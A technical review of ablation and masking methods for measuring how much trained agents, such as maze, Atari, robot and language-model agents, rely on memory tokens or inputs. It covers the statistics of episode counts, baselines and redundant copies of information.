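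*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this model to AI agents in general. A constant failure rate gives an agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the example, the half-life falls from about 690 steps to about 140.

The constant rate is an assumption, and success rates on tasks of different lengths can't confirm it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences in difficulty between tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall during a task when it doesn't. Suppose the agent never makes an error in half of all mazes and has a 1% error rate per step in the other half. The average rate is 0.5%, but 57% of episodes survive 200 steps, compared with the 37% that a constant 0.5% rate would give. Repeated runs of the same mazes would reveal the mixture, because the agent would keep failing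 in the same ones.

Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The results suggest that the failure rate of five frontier models rises during a task, although this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating failure rate in language-model agents. The figures of 82% and 37% are best read as illustrating scale.

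Errors that aren't fatal can also add up. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a small error can move an imitation policy into a state that its demonstrations rarely covered, where it is likely to make further errors. In a simple model, each step multiplies the robot's existing deviation from its path by a factor $g$ and adds a new error $e$:

$$d_{t+1}=g\,d_t+e.$$

With equally large errors at each step, the deviation never exceeds $10e$ when $g=0.9$, because the robot corrects itself, but it reaches about $2{,}600e$ after 200 steps when $g=1.02$.

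*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that such exponential growth can occur even when the controlled system is stable, because the feedback between the system and an imperfect policy can be unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore distinguishes a policy's error on the expert's states from its error in closed loop, where its actions determine what it observes next. A masked policy is in effect an imperfect imitation of the intact one, so measuring how masking changes its actions on recorded episodes can understate the damage in closed loop.

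### Masking once, from some step on, or throughout

Closed-loop tests also require a decision about when to mask. Imagine two T-Maze policies that always succeed and always have the cue available in their context. One stores the cue in its position by walking along the left or right wall, much like the first agent in Suau's maze. The other looks the cue up at the junction. If the experimenter replaces the cue with a random one, their success rates are:

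| When the cue is random | Policy that follows the wall | Policy that looks back at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | 50% | 100% |
| From the second step on | 100% | 50% |
| Throughout | 50% | 50% |

Masking the cue throughout the episode shows that both policies depend on it, but not when they use it. Masking at a single step tests whether the policy needs the token then and can't recover afterwards. Masking from some step onward tests whether the policy still needs the token after having a chance to act on it or copy it elsewhere. If a study reports only that "the cue was masked", readers can't tell which row of this table its result corresponds to.

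### Reliance on a token for what?

An ablation can affect one outcome and not another, as it does with diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in some at each step. (The blanks are part of how the model writes and are separate from an experimenter's masking.) In *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network to choose which blanks to fill. This network receives the language model's confidence at each position, a vector marking the remaining blanks, and the current time step. Its reward favours correct answers produced in few steps.

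Jazbec and colleagues then set the time, the vector of blanks, or both to zero in a trained policy. Accuracy fell in every case except when they zeroed only the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average number of steps changed by at most 1.2, and the policy normally needs about 50 on GSM8K. The policy therefore relies on the vector of blanks for accuracy but hardly at all for speed. A nearly unchanged average doesn't show that the policy kept making the same choices, since it may have filled different blanks at the same pace.

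Some of the lost accuracy may come from spoofing. A zero in the vector of blanks marks a position as already filled, so a vector of all zeros means the answer is finished, and the policy never has to make a decision in that state.

Robot experiments have a similar problem with time limits. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four robot policies by how long they took to place objects in a bin. One policy ranked third on a measure based on average completion time but first on another that compared its times with a human's. If masking makes a robot hesitate, its success rate may barely change under a generous time limit but fall sharply under a strict one.

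### Floors and ceilings

RATE's fall from 100% to 50% with noisy memory tokens might look like keeping half its performance, but 50% is what a policy without memory gets. The share of performance retained should be measured from a floor $J_0$:

$$R=\frac{J(\tilde\pi)-J_0}{J(\pi)-J_0}.$$

For RATE, $R=(0.5-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0$. For the toy policy with opposite-cue donors, $R=-1$, and the negative value means that it does worse than the floor.

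The right floor depends on the question. To test whether the masked policy can still do anything useful, a reasonable floor is the score of a random agent, which would be close to zero because the agent would rarely reach the junction. To test whether the policy still uses its memory, the floor should be the score of the best policy without memory.

In the diffusion experiments, filling blanks at random gave 46.6% accuracy on GSM8K with 64 steps, and the learned policy reached 76.6% with about 51. If an ablation reduced that policy to 60%, dividing by 76.6 would give 78% of performance retained, but using random filling as the floor would give only 45%. The 45% is approximate because the floor rises with the number of steps, to 72.6% at 256. The ratio $R$ also becomes unreliable when the intact policy is barely above the floor, because a small error in either score can then change it greatly.

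The success rate can also hide the effect of masking memory. If an agent can turn back after choosing the wrong arm of a maze, it may finish every episode with or without its memory, so the success rate stays at 100% and only the time taken shows that the memory helped.

### How many episodes

A success rate $p$ measured over $n$ independent episodes has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

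At 90% success, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 episodes and 3 points with 100. For ten episodes, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, gives 95% margins of about 30 points near 50% success and 19 points near 90%. The second margin extends beyond 100%, so the approximation behind it fails for small samples. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For ten successes in ten episodes, it runs from 72% to 100%, so a policy with a perfect score after masking may still have become considerably worse. Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that state the number of real-robot trials per condition, ten is the most common number.

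To compare two independent sets of episodes, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Telling 90% success from 85% then takes about 680 episodes per condition. Larger differences take far fewer episodes to detect. *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 trials per policy for telling 60% success from 70%.

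Pairing can reduce the number. The experimenter runs the intact and the masked policy from the same starting conditions, and in a simulator also with the same random seed. Only pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails carry information about the difference. If $p_d$ is the share of such pairs and $\Delta$ the difference in success, the formula in *PhAIL* is

$$N\approx\frac{\big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_d}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_d-\Delta^2}\big)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

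For a drop of five points, this gives about 155 pairs (of two episodes each) if masking only turns successes into failures, so that $p_d=0.05$. It gives about 310 pairs for $p_d=0.10$ and 780 for $p_d=0.25$. (Arkhangelskiy prints 600 and 1,500 for the last two, about double what the formula gives.) If the paired outcomes are unrelated, $p_d$ is 0.22 when success falls from 90% to 85%, and pairing does not reduce the number of episodes needed. This can happen in long, chaotic episodes, where one different action changes everything after it.

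Treating overlapping intervals as proof that there is no significant difference is a common mistake, which *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns against. With 500 episodes per condition, the intervals around 90% and 85% overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. Another common mistake is to keep adding episodes until an ordinary test becomes significant, which produces too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a sequential test that allows early stopping. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which carry more information per episode. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 trials scored as success or failure but only 18 with a continuous score.

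Measuring the next action gives a number at every step, but the steps of one episode are not independent, so a hundred episodes of 90 steps don't amount to 9,000 separate observations. Arkhangelskiy therefore resamples whole episodes when computing intervals, and the same method applies unchanged to average divergences.

### Training seeds and many tokens

Running more episodes makes the estimate for one trained network more precise, but networks trained in the same way from other random starting weights may rely on different tokens. Suppose reliance varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With three runs, the standard error of the mean is at least 0.058 however many episodes each network plays, and the 95% interval extends about 0.25 in each direction. Abuelsamen recommends reporting results from three seeds as a range for this reason. The margins that Jazbec and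 colleagues report for their main results come from three test runs of a single trained policy, chosen from two. These margins leave out variation between training runs, so they are adequate for a claim about that policy but not for one about policies trained by their method.

Testing many tokens makes false alarms more likely. If none of 20 tokens matters and the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance below 5%. Telling 90% from 85% then takes about 1,300 unpaired episodes per condition instead of 680. Screening the tokens by how much they change the next action, then running whole episodes only for the few that stand out, often takes less compute. Those episodes should be new, because the largest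 measured effect among 20 is probably inflated by chance. A screen based on average divergence could miss a token that matters only at the junction, so it should also look at the largest change within each episode.

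## What happened when agents lost their memory or part of what they saw?

In *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens*, Agarwal, Andrews and Kahou (2024) masked the memory of DART, an agent that plays Atari video games. Separately, they masked a quarter, half, three quarters and all of what it saw on the screen. They reported the scores for five games. Most masking experiments on trained agents test only one kind of token at one strength.

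### DART's single memory token

DART learns a game from about two hours of play. It uses this experience to train a world model, a network that predicts the next screen and reward, and then practises inside the world model's predictions for up to 20 steps at a time. An encoder turns each screen into 16 tokens, which it picks from a learned list of 512 codes. The policy is a six-layer transformer that reads these tokens together with two others:

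$$[\text{CLS},\;z_t^1,\dots,z_t^{16},\;\text{MEM}_{t-1}].$$

CLS is a learned vector that starts out the same at every step, and its position collects information from the other positions. The network's final output at that position, $h_t$, determines the action and also becomes the next memory token, so $\text{MEM}_t=h_t$. The policy therefore carries information from one step to the next only through this vector, which could supply what one screen can't show, such as the direction a ball is moving.

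The table shows how much of its score above random play DART kept under each kind of masking. In Boxing, for example, random play scores 0.1, while DART scored 83.0 without masking and 51.14 with half of the screen tokens masked. DART therefore kept 51.04 of its 82.9 points above random play, or 62%.

| Game | Random play | Intact DART | Memory masked | 25% of screen masked | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
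| Boxing | 0.1 | 83.0 | 98% | 94% | 62% | 19% | −14% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 125.7 | 90% | 81% | 42% | 39% | 21% |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 7,772.5 | 103% | 95% | 35% | 13% | 12% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 895.8 | 77% | 51% | 17% | 4% | 9% |
| KungFuMaster | 258.5 | 23,744.3 | 86% | 69% | 40% | 19% | 6% |

Masking the memory lowered the score by at most 23%, whereas masking half of the screen lowered it by 38% to 83%. Masking just a quarter of the screen also lowered the score more than masking the memory in all five games, although a quarter of the screen is about four tokens and the memory is one. Both kinds of masking lowered the score most in Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine among divers and enemies.

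Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Road Runner improved without memory because the screen already contains everything the agent needs. That would explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. The gain is only 249 points on a score of 7,772, so chance may be enough to explain it.

The same table includes DART without its position vectors, which give the policy each token's place on the screen. The share that remained was 5% in Boxing, 59% in Amidar, 13% in Road Runner, 3% in KungFuMaster and slightly below zero in Seaquest. In every game but Amidar, removing the vectors did more damage than masking half of the tokens.

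### Playing blind

DART computes its memory token from the previous step's screen tokens and the previous memory token. If all screen tokens are masked from the first step on, no information about the game ever enters the memory, and the policy's action probabilities at each step would be the same whatever happened on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues describe this fully masked agent as attending solely to its memory token, but the setup can't test how well DART plays from memory.

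The last column therefore shows what a player can score without seeing the screen. In Road Runner and Amidar, this blind score is well above that of random play, presumably because favouring certain buttons earns some points there. Using random play as the baseline thus overstates how much of the score survives masking in those games. If the baseline in Road Runner were the blind score of 961, the share that survives with half of the screen masked would fall from 35% to 26%, and with three quarters masked it would be almost zero.

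In Boxing, the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. Random play roughly breaks even, but the fully masked DART lost by about 12 points, so masking did not make its behaviour random. Masking probably left the policy with a fixed habit that happens to favour the opponent, much as the toy T-Maze policy always turned left when its memory was zeroed.

In Seaquest, DART scored 142 with the whole screen masked but only 104 with three quarters masked. Seeing a few misleading fragments of the screen might be worse than seeing nothing, especially if different tokens are masked at each step. But the difference is only about two early kills, which are worth 20 points each, and the paper gives no measure of spread for any of the masking results.

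The only relevant figure in the appendix is the standard deviation of the intact agent's KungFuMaster score across the five training runs, which is 3,272 points. Masking the memory lowered the average score by 3,366. If the masked scores vary as much and come from independent runs, the drop is about 1.6 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. Masking the same five trained networks would allow a paired comparison, which might be much more precise.

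Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the researchers masked finished policies or trained new ones without the tokens. The full code wasn't available to check, because the repository that Agarwal and colleagues published for DART was still headed "Full code to be released soon" in July 2026. The scores are weak evidence for each possibility. A policy trained without the tokens should learn at least to match random play in Boxing, so a loss by 12 points suggests that the researchers masked a finished policy. But a policy that had never encountered a mask would have to be surprisingly robust to keep 95% of its Road Runner score with a quarter of the screen missing, which suggests retraining. If they did retrain, the table doesn't measure how much DART itself relies on these tokens.

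### Attention maps compared with masking

Agarwal and colleagues say that tracking memory is crucial in Breakout, Krull and Private Eye. None of these games is in the masking table. The evidence for them comes from attention maps, which show how much weight each position gives to each of the others, averaged over the attention heads and 20 randomly chosen moments of play. The memory token receives considerable weight in these three games and little in Amidar.

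The two methods can be compared only on Amidar, the one game with both a published map and a masking result. They agree, since masking the memory reduced performance by only 10%. The claim about Breakout is also plausible, because a single screen doesn't show where the ball is heading. The claim about Private Eye is more doubtful. The paper gives following clues as an example of what memory does there, but DART's score of 766 is only about 1% of the way from random play to a human's 69,571. An agent that plays this badly may attend heavily to its memory without benefiting much from it.

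A short calculation shows what an attention map leaves out. Suppose a head gives the memory token weight $w$ and value $v$, and let $r$ be the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is $z=wv+(1-w)r$. Blocking attention to the memory leaves $r$, so the change is

$$z-r=w\,(v-r).$$

A map shows $w$ but not $v-r$, and the effect of blocking the memory depends on both. With $w=0.8$, $v=2.0$ and $r=1.9$, blocking the memory changes the output by 0.08. With $w=0.05$, $v=12$ and $r=2$, it changes the output by 0.5, although the token would look negligible on the map.

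DART's design adds another difficulty, because every position in its policy can attend to every other, so information from the screen and from memory mixes from the first layer on. Attention to the memory position in the fourth layer may therefore be retrieving something the agent has just seen.

In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) both measured attention and intervened on it. Their agent keeps up to 32 recent steps in a buffer and summarizes everything older in four tokens, which it rewrites whenever the buffer fills. In the game Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches the same dark room for a hidden key and then a door, so remembering where they are saves a lot of searching.

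To make the summary harder to read, they subtracted a number $\beta$ from its attention scores. If the summary originally had a total weight of $w$, its new weight is

$$w'=\frac{w\,e^{-\beta}}{1-w+w\,e^{-\beta}}.$$

With $w=0.5$, for example, $\beta=2$ reduces the weight to 0.12, and an infinite $\beta$ blocks the summary completely. The agent performed worse as $\beta$ grew. With the summary completely blocked, it performed about as well as an agent trained without one, which opened 2.0 doors in 500 steps, compared with 29.1 for the intact agent. Blocking the earlier steps in the buffer hurt performance about as much, so this agent relied on both its recent and its older memories.

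They also replaced the summary with the one from another room, and on its next attempt the agent tended to go where the key was in that room. This shows that the content of the summary steered the agent, which a lower score alone would not show. Clearing the summary at every rewrite removed its benefit in all four test environments and all three training runs. In the T-Maze, the agent then did no better than one that always turns the same way.

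The attention measurements agree with these results. The agent gave the four positions holding its summary far more attention than the version trained without memory gave the same positions. That version is a useful baseline because a network may give some attention to positions that contain nothing useful. DART's attention maps have no such baseline.

### Noise in RATE's two memories

RATE has both memory tokens and cached hidden states, so researchers can compare the two kinds of memory. Cherepanov and colleagues report that when noise in the memory tokens cut RATE's T-Maze success to 50%, the agent turned in the same direction every time, regardless of the cue.

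Their settings make this result less surprising. They recommend turning the cache off in the T-Maze because they found that caching kept RATE from remembering the cue. If the tested model followed this recommendation, only the memory tokens could carry information from the first segment to the last. Any model that solved the maze would have had to rely on them, so the noise test confirmed that the architecture worked as intended.

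Both routes are available in the other test environment, ViZDoom-Two-Colors. The agent is in a room full of acid that steadily drains its health. A pillar in the middle is red or green and disappears after 45 steps. Picking up objects of the pillar's colour restores health and earns a reward, while objects of the other colour remove about as much health. The agent can't see its health or its rewards, so it has to remember the pillar's colour.

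In this environment, replacing the cached hidden states with noise hurt performance more than replacing the memory tokens did. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that memory tokens matter most when relevant events are rare, and cached states when they are frequent. However, their listed settings for this environment use 15 memory tokens and 100 cached states, so noise in the cache disturbs far more of what the network reads. It might have done more damage even if both stores had held the same information.

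### An agent that already knows the cue

Cherepanov and colleagues estimated the best possible score by training a Decision Transformer that receives the cue directly, as an extra vector at both ends of its context. In T-Mazes of 480 and 900 steps, this "oracle" always succeeded, while RATE succeeded 90% of the time and an ordinary Decision Transformer 50%. Since the oracle always reached the junction and turned correctly, RATE's remaining failures probably come from its memory.

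The rewards in ViZDoom show more clearly what memory contributes:

| Pillar | Decision Transformer | RATE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7.2 | 38.2 | 55.3 |
| Green | 42.3 | 44.7 | 57.2 |
| Both | 24.8 | 41.5 | 56.5 |

Overall, RATE closes 53% of the gap between the ordinary Decision Transformer and the oracle. Almost all of this improvement comes from episodes with a red pillar. The ordinary Decision Transformer seems to collect green objects by default, which works well when green is correct. In those episodes, RATE's advantage of 2.4 points is well within the margin of error.

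This makes another of their noise tests puzzling. They mixed noise into RATE's memory tokens in increasing amounts,

$$\text{memory}'=(1-\alpha)\,\text{memory}+\alpha\,\text{noise},$$

and left the cache intact. As $\alpha$ rose to 0.5, performance fell in the episodes with a green pillar, and only after that did it fall in those with a red one. Their explanation is that the memory tokens mostly record red pillars, to counteract a bias in the training data. This fits the table, but it seems to predict the opposite order. If RATE shares the Decision Transformer's default, an agent that loses its record of a red pillar should go back to collecting green, and its score should suffer in the red episodes first. Perhaps the network reads moderate noise as a weak signal for red. In that case, the early losses come from a false memory and not from a missing one.

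Cherepanov and colleagues also tried removing the pillar from the room, which avoids this problem. The cue then never reaches either kind of memory, and every vector in the network still comes from a real image, although of a room the agent never saw in training. However, they give two conflicting accounts of how the Decision Transformer behaved without the pillar, so this test is a poor basis for comparing it with RATE.

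*μVLA* (2026) makes a similar comparison with an oracle for a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The researchers trained versions with and without 64 memory tokens on five simulated tasks. Their oracle sees the first camera image again at every step. The best version with memory succeeded in 84% of episodes, the oracle in 85%, and a version without memory in 48% when it received its training data in the same order. The paper's headline figure of 42% for the policy without memory is a less fair comparison because that policy received the data in a different order.

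About 86% of the improvement from 48% to 84% comes from two tasks that require remembering what an object looked like. In one of them, the robot must pick out the colour it saw at the start from five options, and success rose from 9% to 93%. In a shell game, where the robot must keep track of a hidden object, success rose only from 90% to 95%. Evidently, we can't judge how much memory helps on a task just from a benchmark labelling it a "memory task".

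This kind of oracle isn't always an upper bound. When the robot had to intercept a moving object, memory gave 47% success and the oracle 45%. The first image can't show how fast the object is moving. Memory also did better when the robot had to return an object to where it was, with 99% success against the oracle's 94%.

Memory tokens didn't always help either. When the learning signal could not pass back from one step to the previous one, a policy with the same 64 tokens averaged 57%, with 40% success in the five-colour task. These networks were all trained separately, so the results don't measure how much any one of them relies on its memory.

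### Robots with another episode's memory

The clearest result from a trained robot policy comes from replacing its memory. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested robot policies by giving them the history of an episode with the opposite target. Each policy failed in all 48 of its episodes by going for the target from the other episode. Even with so few episodes, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate reaches only 7.4%. The robot carried out the wrong task competently, so the drop to zero was not because it had stopped functioning.

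In a further test, the researchers cleared a policy's memory during an episode, and success fell whichever of three stages they cleared it at. Later restoring a small part of the memory, a protected record of 4,096 bytes, partly reversed the drop and worked as well as rebuilding the whole memory.

In other robot experiments, memory made little difference. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a robot played a shell game twice, and deleting its records of the first attempt left success on the second at 86.5%. This is a weak test of memory because the scoring counts any touch of the correct cup, so a robot that touches a wrong cup first can presumably still succeed. In another case, memory was harmful. Success with a trained memory module was 18.4% when the module did not keep its contents between episodes and 10.2% when it did, a drop of 8.2 points (95% interval 4.0 to 12.6).

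The same study shows how changes in both directions can cancel out. In a task about remembering one of three colours, one intervention changed the outcome of 16.06% of episodes but raised the success rate by only 3.63 percentage points, so about 9.8% of episodes changed from failure to success and 6.2% from success to failure. The researchers conclude that behaviour is sensitive to memory, but say they haven't established that it depends on the specific fact the task requires.

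*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 800 episodes across 16 tasks. Removing the component that lets the agent decide when to access its memory lowered the success rate from 67.4% to 55.5%. In 123 episodes only the intact agent succeeded, and in 28 only the ablated one did, a split far too uneven to be chance. Success fell by 17.2 percentage points on the ten tasks in which the agent keeps notes and by 3.0 on the other six. A loss concentrated in the tasks where the agent uses the component is more convincing than an equal loss on every task.

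That paper also finds that the whole system beats another system, FrameSamp, by 21.6 points. Something in the design other than the memory must have contributed to this advantage on two of the tasks, where the system did moderately or much better than FrameSamp even though ablating its memory hardly affected it.

### Language-model agents without their notes

Language-model agents often save notes to files because their context window eventually fills up. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested trained agents at the point where they first lose their old context and have to continue from these notes. The researchers continued each run in three ways: with the original notes, with blank notes, and with notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. Everything else, including the state of the task, stayed the same.

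Blank notes lowered the average success rate by 14.1 points and wrong notes by 11.5. Both lowered success in all four environments. Blank notes reduced it most in a shopping environment, by 29.4 points, and wrong notes reduced it most in a research environment, by 16.7 points.

Wrong notes did slightly less harm on average than no notes, whereas the robots with an opposite-target history failed completely. The difference probably comes from the donors. An opposite-target history is wrong about the one thing the robot needs to remember, while notes from another shopping task may still contain useful advice about how the shop works. An agent can also notice that its notes describe a different task and ignore them. The size of the loss therefore depends on what the two tasks have in common, so 11.5 points is not a reliable measure of the value of having the right notes.

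*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) divides an agent's memory more finely. A learned program turns the agent's history into a state with separate fields, such as its progress, its recent observations and the places it has already searched. Before each decision, the researchers copied this state, deleted one of eight groups of fields from the copy, and gave the agent only the edited copy. The program kept updating the complete state, so the deletion affected the agent's decisions without corrupting the record it would receive later.

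Seven of the eight deletions lowered success, and in each case the confidence interval excluded zero. The largest losses came from deleting progress, recent observations and the record of places already searched. Deleting the fields that describe the agent's goal had no measurable effect. The agent almost certainly needed to know its goal, but the instructions in its prompt already contained it.

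## If hiding a token changes nothing, is the token unused?

An ablation that leaves the score unchanged is weak evidence that a policy doesn't use the hidden tokens. The policy may use them but be able to get the same information elsewhere, such as from the prompt that repeated the agent's goal.

Suppose a T-Maze shows the cue on two signs, one at step 1 and one at step 2, and a trained policy can choose the correct turn from either. Hiding either sign alone leaves its success rate at 100%, but hiding both lowers it to 50%. Someone who hid only one sign at a time would measure zero reliance on each, and might conclude that the policy doesn't use the cue.

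### Copies in real documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens when models answer questions about long documents. A report may show a number in a chart, restate it in the text and repeat it in the summary, while a benchmark names only one of these places as the source. The researchers gave four models six pages at a time, covering first only the named source and then every copy of the fact they had found. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

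| Model | Named source hidden | All known copies hidden | Named source hidden, no known copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the named source was masked but not when all copies were masked. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the size of the masks doesn't explain the result. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model in the first two columns.

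Some answers survived even when the researchers had hidden every copy of the fact they knew of. GPT-6.1 gave 19 such answers, and in 14 of them the fact was still visible somewhere that a text search had missed. So a null result can also come from an incomplete list of copies.

Hiding one passage shows whether the model needs that passage, but other copies must be hidden too to show whether it needs the fact the passage states. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test reveals which copy the model read. The T-Maze policy might read the first sign and use the second only when the first is missing, or it might do the reverse, and the scores would be the same.

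### Hiding sets, keeping sets and changing the maze

The most direct remedy is to hide all the copies together, but the experimenter has to know where they are. Otherwise, they have to search combinations of tokens, and twenty tokens form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million sets in total. Telling 90% success from 85% takes 680 episodes per condition, so testing the pairs alone would take about 129,000 episodes.

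Searching for copies can narrow the choice. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the named source, then looked for other passages that might contain it and had the model check each one. Hiding the passages that passed produced 78% of the additional effect of hiding every annotated copy. A cruder rule, which hid every passage containing a matching number or phrase, found more copies and reduced correct answers even more. But it hid three times the area and did more unrelated damage. On questions without copies, it changed whether the answer was correct in 9.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the checked passages.

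The opposite test, called keep-only, hides everything except the tokens in question. If $N$ is the set of all tokens under test and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only those in $S$ are visible, the usual single-token test measures $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, and the keep-only test measures $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$. Each of the copied signs has a keep-only effect of $1-0.5=0.5$.

This test has the opposite weakness, since it can miss tokens that are useful only in combination. Suppose each sign shows a zero or a one, and the goal is on the left if the two signs match. One sign alone then doesn't help locate the goal.

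| Maze | Loss from hiding one sign | Gain from keeping only that sign |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the cue | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two pieces, both needed | 0.5 | 0 |

An experimenter can tell these mazes apart by running both tests. The keep-only test creates very unusual inputs because almost everything is missing, so it is better to leave the corridor and walls visible and hide only the tokens that might carry the cue. Even then, a positive result shows only that the token is enough by itself, and the policy may ignore it when the other sign is visible.

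The experimenter can also change the environment so that there is no second copy, by taking the second sign out of the maze or making it point left or right at random. Suau's ice did this by stopping the agent's position from revealing the colour. Every observation is then real, as when Cherepanov and colleagues removed the pillar, but the policy may never have been trained on such a maze.

A robot task in Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, has no such copy to begin with. The robot watches a video in which a cube is either picked up and placed or pushed with a peg, and must then move the cube in the same manner. It faces the same scene after either video, so the current view can't stand in for memory. Yu and colleagues measure what the history $h_t$ adds to the current observation $o_t$ by the conditional mutual information

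$$I(a_t;h_t\mid o_t),$$

which is the average amount by which knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the expert's action $a_t$. At the junction of an ordinary T-Maze with equally likely goals, it is one bit. If another sign at the junction repeats the cue, it is zero. In that maze, a null result from masking memory shows little about whether the policy could have used its memory.

Across the benchmark's 16 tasks, the policy with a 64-token memory succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a separately trained policy without memory. When a real robot had to copy a pattern from a video, the policy without memory failed nine times, and in eight of those failures it began with the same leftward move regardless of what the video showed.

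A language model can also answer from what it learned in training, which no input mask can hide. To detect this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a question that a model had answered with retrieved passages in its input, replaced a number such as a year with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that repeats the false number must have taken it from the passages, while one that gives the original number probably remembered it from training. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from training.

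Their first attempt changed the text of the passages but missed the copies in the titles, so "2016" could still appear in a heading, and the measured rates were about twice as high. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B also reported the false value but said that it looked wrong.

### The interaction between two tokens

The overlap between tokens $i$ and $j$ has a standard measure, the pairwise interaction:

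$$I_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus i)-v(N\setminus j)+v(N\setminus\{i,j\}).$$

This equals the loss from hiding $i$, plus the loss from hiding $j$, minus the loss from hiding both. For the two copies of the cue,

$$I_{12}=1-1-1+0.5=-0.5.$$

The negative value means that hiding both tokens lowers the score by more than the sum of the drops from hiding each alone. For the two signs that must match, the interaction is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=+0.5$, because once one sign is hidden, hiding the other doesn't lower the score further. If the tokens contribute independently to the score, the interaction is zero.

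Tokens can be redundant even when their pairwise interaction is zero. If there are three copies of the cue, hiding any two leaves one, so the policy still succeeds and every pairwise interaction is $1-1-1+1=0$. The policy's need for the cue shows only when all three copies are hidden.

The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the score. Suppose hiding either of two tokens halves an agent's chance of surviving an episode, from 100% to 50%, and hiding both reduces it to 25%. The interaction is then $+0.25$, even though hiding each token halves the chance of survival whether or not the other is hidden. It would be zero if computed from the logarithm of that chance.

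Interactions are noisier than single effects because they combine four measurements. With 100 separate episodes per condition and success near 90%, the interaction has a standard error of 6 percentage points, twice that of a single success rate.

### Hiding tokens at random

Random masking avoids having to choose which sets to test. The experimenter hides each of the $n$ tokens independently with probability $r$, the masking rate, and records the score. The expected score is

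$$f(r)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}(1-r)^{|S|}\,r^{\,n-|S|}\,v(S),$$

where the factor before $v(S)$ is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ stay visible. The curve starts at $f(0)=v(N)$, with everything visible, and ends at $f(1)=v(\varnothing)$.

Its slope at the start follows from what happens at very small rates. The probability of hiding nothing is about $1-nr$, the probability of hiding only token $i$ is about $r$, and hiding two or more is so rare that it doesn't affect the slope. So

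$$f(r)\approx v(N)-r\sum_i\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus i)\big],$$

and the slope at $r=0$ is minus the sum of the single-token effects. For two copies of the cue, these effects are both zero, and the curve starts flat.

At higher rates, hiding a token has a different effect because other tokens are often missing too. Let $D_i(r)$ be the average gain from showing token $i$ when every other token is hidden with probability $r$:

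$$D_i(r)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus i}(1-r)^{|S|}\,r^{\,n-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S\cup i)-v(S)\big].$$

Raising the chance of hiding token $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the expected score by $\delta D_i(r)$. Raising it for all tokens adds up these losses, so

$$f'(r)=-\sum_i D_i(r).$$

At $r=0$, $D_i$ is the ordinary single-token effect, and at $r=1$ it is the keep-only effect. Random masking covers both tests and all values of $r$ between them.

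Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, connected this kind of averaging to the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. To compute it, one adds the tokens in a random order, records how much each raises the score when it joins, and averages over all orders. The connection is

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 D_i(r)\,dr.$$

To see why, suppose each token joins at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the tokens in a random order. If token $i$ joins at time $t$, each of the others has already joined with probability $t$, so the masking rate among the others is $1-t$. Every joining time is equally likely, so averaging over them gives equal weight to every masking rate.

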